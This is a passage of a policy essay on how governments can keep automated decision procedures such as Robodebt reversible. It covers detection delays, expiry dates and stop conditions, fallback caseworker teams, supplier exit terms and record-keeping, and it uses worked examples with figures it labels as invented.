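AI might find faults sooner by testing a procedure on thousands of invented claimants or comparing its decisions with the statute. This would help most with a fault like income apportionment, which went unchallenged for almost thirty years. It would help less where the necessary data, such as people's ethnicity, haven't been recorded. The DWP could fully test its earlier fraud model only for age bias, because it had too little information on other protected characteristics.

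More capable AI could help most with repairing past decisions. Reviewing all of Centrelink's apportioned debts by hand would have taken about 19 million hours, or six years for 2,000 officials. If software had done 90% of the work, the same officials could have finished in about seven months. But the software would have needed payslips that many people had thrown away long before, and guessing the missing figures would have repeated the original mistake.

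Measured examples from the public sector are rare. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) found signs that the department's experiments, including one that uses AI to keep child maintenance payments flowing, were improving service and productivity. This suggests that AI can help with routine work, but it doesn't show that AI can repair a large backlog of wrong decisions. No government appears to have published a test of such repair.

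### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread slowly through institutions even if the technology improves quickly. Organisations have to change their procedures, train people and satisfy regulators, and they move most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about fifty cases where software was used to predict how individuals would behave. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the type of model behind today's chatbots.

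AI has become far more capable since this argument was made, but that doesn't refute it, because the argument is about institutions. The US figures partly support it. Chatbots quickly reached well over 100,000 officials, while high-impact uses remain a small part of the list. Brookings's reasons include a shortage of technical staff, cautious managers and a budget process that starts eighteen months before the money becomes available. The UAE's plan will be a useful test of the argument, at least for a small, wealthy state whose leaders can order a change without an election.

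Slow adoption gives governments longer to learn from each other's mistakes. It doesn't necessarily give any one agency longer to reverse its own procedure, because that time starts when the agency launches it. An agency could spend ten years deciding to automate and then dismiss its caseworkers in the first month after launch.

The people who write safeguards may be slow too. In Britain, most deadlines for carrying out a parliamentary committee's recommendations on AI in government have moved from early 2026 to autumn 2026 or later, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

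### Which assumptions decide the answer?

The window model can show how much each of these changes would matter. As before, reversal is worth 100 million and costs 20 million on the first day, and that cost rises by 16 million each year (g), so the window is five years. The three years officials take are now split into one to detect the fault and two to decide. All figures are still invented.

| Assumption | g (millions) | Window (years) | Detection (years) | Decision (years) | Time to spare (years) |
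|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| AI finds the fault immediately | 16 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost grows twice as fast | 32 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Cost grows twice as fast, AI finds the fault immediately | 32 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cost grows twice as fast, fault is harder to see | 32 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Cost grows half as fast | 8 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Cost grows half as fast, fault is much harder to see | 8 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

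Faster detection can save at most the time detection would otherwise have taken, which is one year here. Doubling g shortens the period in which reversal is feasible by two and a half years. In the cases with usable dates, the median detection time was under a year, so AI that finds faults would often have saved little time. It could have saved much more with Sweden's risk score, which ran for five years before the first warning.

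The benefit is further limited by how long officials take to decide, which was a median of 3.5 years in those cases. At that speed, even if AI found every fault on the first day, officials would be too late once g exceeded 80 / 3.5, or about 23 million a year, only 43% above the starting case. AI could shorten the decision by producing clearer evidence, but Australian officials had legal advice against averaging before Robodebt began.

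Whether more capable AI shortens or lengthens the time in which reversal is feasible probably depends on what a government wants to reverse. AI could lengthen the time available to replace faulty rules, such as Robodebt's income averaging, but shorten the time available to bring back the caseworkers.

If AI errors did more harm, that would also lengthen the time in which reversal is worthwhile. If AI doubled the harm that reversal would prevent, to 200 million, that time would grow from five years to more than eleven.

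The model is most sensitive to what an agency does at launch. If the agency dismisses its caseworkers on the first day, and this raises the initial cost of reversal from 20 million to 90 million, the window for reversal shrinks to seven and a half months. Of the twelve procedures with usable dates, only England's exam grading went from launch to a decision to stop in less time.

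## Which safeguards keep a procedure reversible?

An agency that dismisses its caseworkers on the first day of automation may have only months to reverse the change, so it needs some safeguards in place before the software decides any cases. Most safeguards shorten only one of the four delays. For example, a public register can help outsiders notice a fault, but it doesn't provide staff who can decide cases without the software.

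Canada, the United States and the European Union have all written safeguards into law or official policy. Some of the European duties don't apply yet, so the evidence comes mostly from older cases in which an agency happened to have or lack a safeguard.

### Noticing a fault

Johnson and colleagues divide campaigns against algorithms into six phases. The first two are discovery, when people learn that a system is doing harm, and diagnosis, when they gather evidence about it. A register of automated systems helps mainly with discovery. Diagnosis requires further resources, such as the system's criteria, its test results and someone with enough access to check them.

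The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to publish an assessment of a system's likely impact before using it to make or help make decisions about people. Unless the decisions matter very little, the department must also tell people that software is involved, and it usually has to have an expert review the system and publish the findings. The department chooses the expert, who can be a paid contractor, so the review may not be very independent.

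The Canadian directive covers simple coded rules as well as machine learning. The main American policy, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt's averaging used software of this kind, so an American agency could launch something similar without following the policy. The Canadian directive has a different gap, because it covers only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

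Independent inspection has a fairly good record of finding faults. Inspectors questioned both the British visa tool and the Swedish risk score years before journalists did. But Australia's Ombudsman approved Robodebt after officials misled his investigation, so inspectors need to see the documents and data for themselves. Canada's directive reserves the government's right to test a supplier's software and bring in outside auditors. OMB requires only a reviewer from inside the agency who didn't help develop the system.

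Notice before launch has a mixed record. Lawyers, official advisers or MPs warned about Robodebt, SyRI and England's exam grades in advance, but all three went ahead. A legal duty to give notice can still help later, since failure to meet that duty gave the Arkansas judge grounds to strike down the care algorithm.

These safeguards take time. An agency may also have to show its exact criteria only to inspectors, so that people can't use the criteria to cheat.

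### Changing what happens if nobody acts

In the cases with usable dates, officials took a median of 3.5 years after the first warning to decide to stop the procedure. During that time, a faulty procedure continues by default. With an expiry date, it ends unless someone renews it.

Ofqual designed England's exam model for one summer, so it had something like an expiry date. If Robodebt's authority had run out after two years, ministers would have had to decide whether to renew it in mid-2017, after the tribunal had rejected averaging many times. They might have renewed it anyway, because the Ombudsman had just approved the scheme.

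A review date is much weaker than an expiry date if nothing happens when the review is missed. The Home Office let some of its visa risk profiles run well past their review dates. An expiry date can also be put on the wrong thing. Instead of setting one for the Entry/Exit System's biometric checks, the EU set one for border authorities' power to pause them, which ends in September 2026.

An automatic stop condition takes effect when a specified event occurs, not on a set date. For example, a law could require an agency that loses five tribunal cases on the same legal point to either appeal to a court or stop the procedure. Robodebt would have triggered this rule by May 2017, about two and a half years before the government gave in. At the scheme's average rate of unlawful collection, stopping then would have reduced refunds by roughly A$400 million.

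Stop conditions that rely on statistics are harder to set. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a month appeal against a procedure's decisions and 10% of them usually win. If the procedure must stop whenever at least 15 appeals succeed in a month, chance alone will stop it about once every 14 months. A threshold of 20 would cause a false alarm only about once in 40 years. But if a fault doubles the success rate to 20%, the higher threshold has only a 54% chance of being reached in any one month, compared with 92% for the lower one. An agency could investigate when 15 appeals succeed in a month and stop the procedure when 20 do.

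No such threshold works if people can't appeal, like most refused visitors to Britain, or don't know that they should.

Expiry dates and stop conditions also create uncertainty. A disabled person can't plan around care hours that may lapse in June, and a supplier that might lose its contract early will probably charge more. It is safer to put the expiry date on the software's authority to make decisions and let the benefit continue, though this works only if the agency has another way to decide cases.

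Green would have the main decision about whether to use an algorithm made before launch, when stopping is easiest. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show evidence that any human oversight would work, since reviewers often accept what software recommends. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Canada does a little of this. A department's most senior official must approve high-impact systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve very high-impact ones. Both approaches slow down good systems as well as bad ones.

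### What American agencies stopped

OMB's memo M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document minimum practices for every high-impact use of AI. These included testing before launch, a schedule for reassessment, an independent review, continued monitoring and a chance for people to appeal. If a use didn't comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

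Agencies had two legitimate ways to avoid this. Small, short pilots were exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certified them. That officer could also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but had to recertify the waiver every year. The second ground for a waiver is worrying for reversibility because an agency can most easily claim it for a system it can no longer work without.

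FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how agencies responded. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their published lists of AI uses.

| Agency | Response in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on its practices for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
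| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one pilot, and listed no appeal process for two other uses |
| Energy | Relabelled two high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use, and had another that did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

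The deadline ended some uses, but apparently not many. Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one that excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need the waiver.

The departments that published nothing included those responsible for immigration enforcement and public health insurance, where stopping a system could matter most. Homeland Security had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

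An agency that enforces a deadline against itself has a reason to relabel a system or miss the date. The deadline would be harder to avoid if an outside body could reject a label or order a late agency to switch a system off.

### A stop button needs something behind it

*Article 14* of Europe's AI Act says that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. High-risk uses include many in public services, policing and migration. Under *Article 26*, an organisation that has reason to think its system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator.

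These duties did not yet apply in December 2026. In July, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including those in public services, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

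A benefits agency that launched a system in late 2026 could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before the stop duty applied. A private lender might never have to comply if it left its old scoring model unchanged. This gives lenders a reason to keep old software, even though the law is meant to make software safer.

A safe state is easier to define for a machine than for an agency. A factory robot is usually safe when it stops moving, but if a benefits system stops, claimants don't get paid, so a stop button is useful only if the agency has a fallback.

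Canada comes closer to requiring a fallback. For decisions with more than a small impact, the 2023 text of its directive on automated decision-making requires recovery strategies and business continuity plans "should the automated decision system be unavailable". This duty is mainly about outages, and during an earlier review the Government of Canada proposed aligning its wording with the government's security policy. A second copy of the software would help if a server failed, but it would repeat any error in the rules. The government planned to publish another revision in late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, so the current wording may differ.

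England's exam grades are the best evidence that a fallback works, and Denmark's debt collection shows what can happen without one. A fallback is harder to maintain for a permanent procedure, because staff forget how to do work they no longer do, as happened to AccComp's accountants.

Three measures would help an agency keep its fallback usable:

- A small team can decide a random share of real cases from the beginning, without seeing the software's answer. This keeps their skills fresh, and comparing their decisions with the software's can also reveal faults.
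- One office can switch the software off for a week each year. The agency then learns how many cases a person can decide in a day, and which forms and records no longer exist.
- When an agency introduces a new procedure, it can run the old one alongside it for some months and compare the results.

Each safeguard has a drawback. The team is expensive, the rehearsal makes some people wait longer, and running two systems in parallel means paying for both, as SCHUFA is doing with its old and new scores.

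### What would a fallback team be worth?

The figures in this example are invented. A benefits agency uses software to decide 600,000 claims a year. A caseworker can decide 1,200 a year, so the agency would need 500 caseworkers to do all the work by hand. It keeps 50, who decide a random tenth of the claims. Their wages cost 4 million a year, and training and an annual rehearsal cost another 1 million.

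If the agency discovers a serious fault, it has to recruit and train the rest of the staff it needs, which takes 18 months without a fallback team and six months with a team of 50 experienced people to teach them. Each month of waiting costs 6 million, in wrong decisions if the software stays on or in unpaid claims if the agency turns it off.

A late reversal costs 18 × 6 = 108 million and a reversal with the team costs 6 × 6 = 36 million, so the team saves 72 million if a fault occurs. The team costs 5 million a year, which is worth paying if the yearly chance of such a fault is above 5 / 72, or about 7%.

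| Assumption | Expected saving (millions a year) | Saving minus cost (millions a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a fault each year | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| 10% chance | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% chance, but officials act on only half of faults | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| 10% chance, and the team also finds the fault six months sooner | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| 10% chance, but the agency counts only 40% of the harm | 2.9 | −2.1 |

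The third row shows why a fallback is worth more alongside an expiry date or a stop condition. If officials are likely to ignore a fault, the agency is paying people to be ready for an order they may never receive. The last row shows why an agency that considers only its own budget might cut the team. A legislature that wants a fallback would probably have to fund it separately or require it by law.

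The chance of a fault is the hardest figure to estimate. In New South Wales, only about 0.4% of automated systems seemed to end each year. If the chance of a fault serious enough to require stopping a system were the same, the team would save about 300,000 a year and cost 5 million. The true chance is probably higher, because agencies keep many faulty systems running, but a full-time team still makes sense only for procedures that could do a lot of harm. For a parking permit system, a written manual and a rehearsal every year or two might be enough.

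### Leaving a supplier

An agency may also have to leave its software vendor. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) tells American agencies to consider whether they can move their data and whether a new system will work with their existing ones. Before they buy, they should use product demonstrations to look for signs of lock-in. They should license AI in a way that avoids lock-in, and make sure that the parts needed to run and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary.

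The policy covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and older contracts that they extend after that date. It doesn't cover national security systems, so it would not have helped the Pentagon remove Claude from its classified networks. Most of its wording on lock-in says what agencies "should" do and leaves them to write the terms. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and use them in later ones. Agencies that have already had to leave a supplier would be good first sources for these lessons.

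The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, sets firmer limits for cloud services. A provider can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay on technical grounds. The customer gets at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching. Some of the duties don't apply to services that are mostly custom-built for one customer, and these services may be the hardest to replace. Proposed amendments to the Data Act were still under negotiation after the July 2026 changes to the AI Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

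These limits apply only to the provider's share of the work. The customer still has to rebuild its own workflows and test whether the new system decides cases the same way. The British competition regulator named fees as one reason cloud customers rarely switch. If European customers switch much more often after January 2027, that will be evidence for the regulator's view.

Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU have had a stricter duty since January 2025. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires them to have an exit plan for every outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. They must test the plan, review it periodically and identify another supplier or a way to do the work themselves. They must also be able to leave the service without disrupting their business or their service to customers. The duty could cover the software a bank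 uses to decide who gets a loan, but it doesn't apply to a benefits agency or a tax office.

Both laws are too recent to have affected most of the earlier cases, so Indiana is still the best evidence for exit terms. The state could leave IBM quickly partly because it took over the subcontracts. An exit plan could still fail if a large supplier collapsed and all its customers tried to move at once. Keeping a second supplier ready reduces that risk, but the agency must pay for two systems.

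### Keeping what repair will need

To correct a past decision, an agency needs the facts behind it. Centrelink often lacked these for its apportioned debts. For each decision, an agency should ideally record the facts it used, their sources, the version of the rules or model, the result, and any change an official made.

The most important safeguard is to store the facts behind each decision. If a court rejects a rule, the agency can apply the correct rule to the stored facts without running the old software again. It may still need the old version to find out which people the fault affected. Canada's directive helps by requiring departments to obtain and keep every released version of a supplier's software. Keeping old versions is harder with a language model that runs on its supplier's computers, since the supplier may retire it. Even the same model might give a different answer the second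 time, so the agency should store the original answer too.

Europe's AI Act will require organisations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, with a minimum of six months. The delays in the earlier cases were much longer. If officials take a year to detect a fault and another three and a half years to decide to stop using the system, an agency that keeps only the minimum will have logs for about a ninth of the decisions it needs to check. Other laws may require it to keep records for longer, but people who want to challenge old decisions shouldn't have to depend on those laws.

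Storage is cheap. If each decision took up two megabytes, again an invented figure, an agency making a million decisions a year would accumulate 20 terabytes in ten years, which fits on one large hard drive. The greater risk is to privacy, because a store of people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances is valuable to thieves and tempting to other agencies. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping old records separate, limiting who can open them, and deleting them once people can no longer challenge the decisions.

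Good records also let agencies reopen decisions that people thought were final. Someone who has planned around a benefit for years could owe money because the government made a mistake. A benefits agency could avoid this by correcting only the errors that left people worse off, as England did with its exam grades. It would not recover what it had overpaid, but people would have no reason to fear asking for a review.
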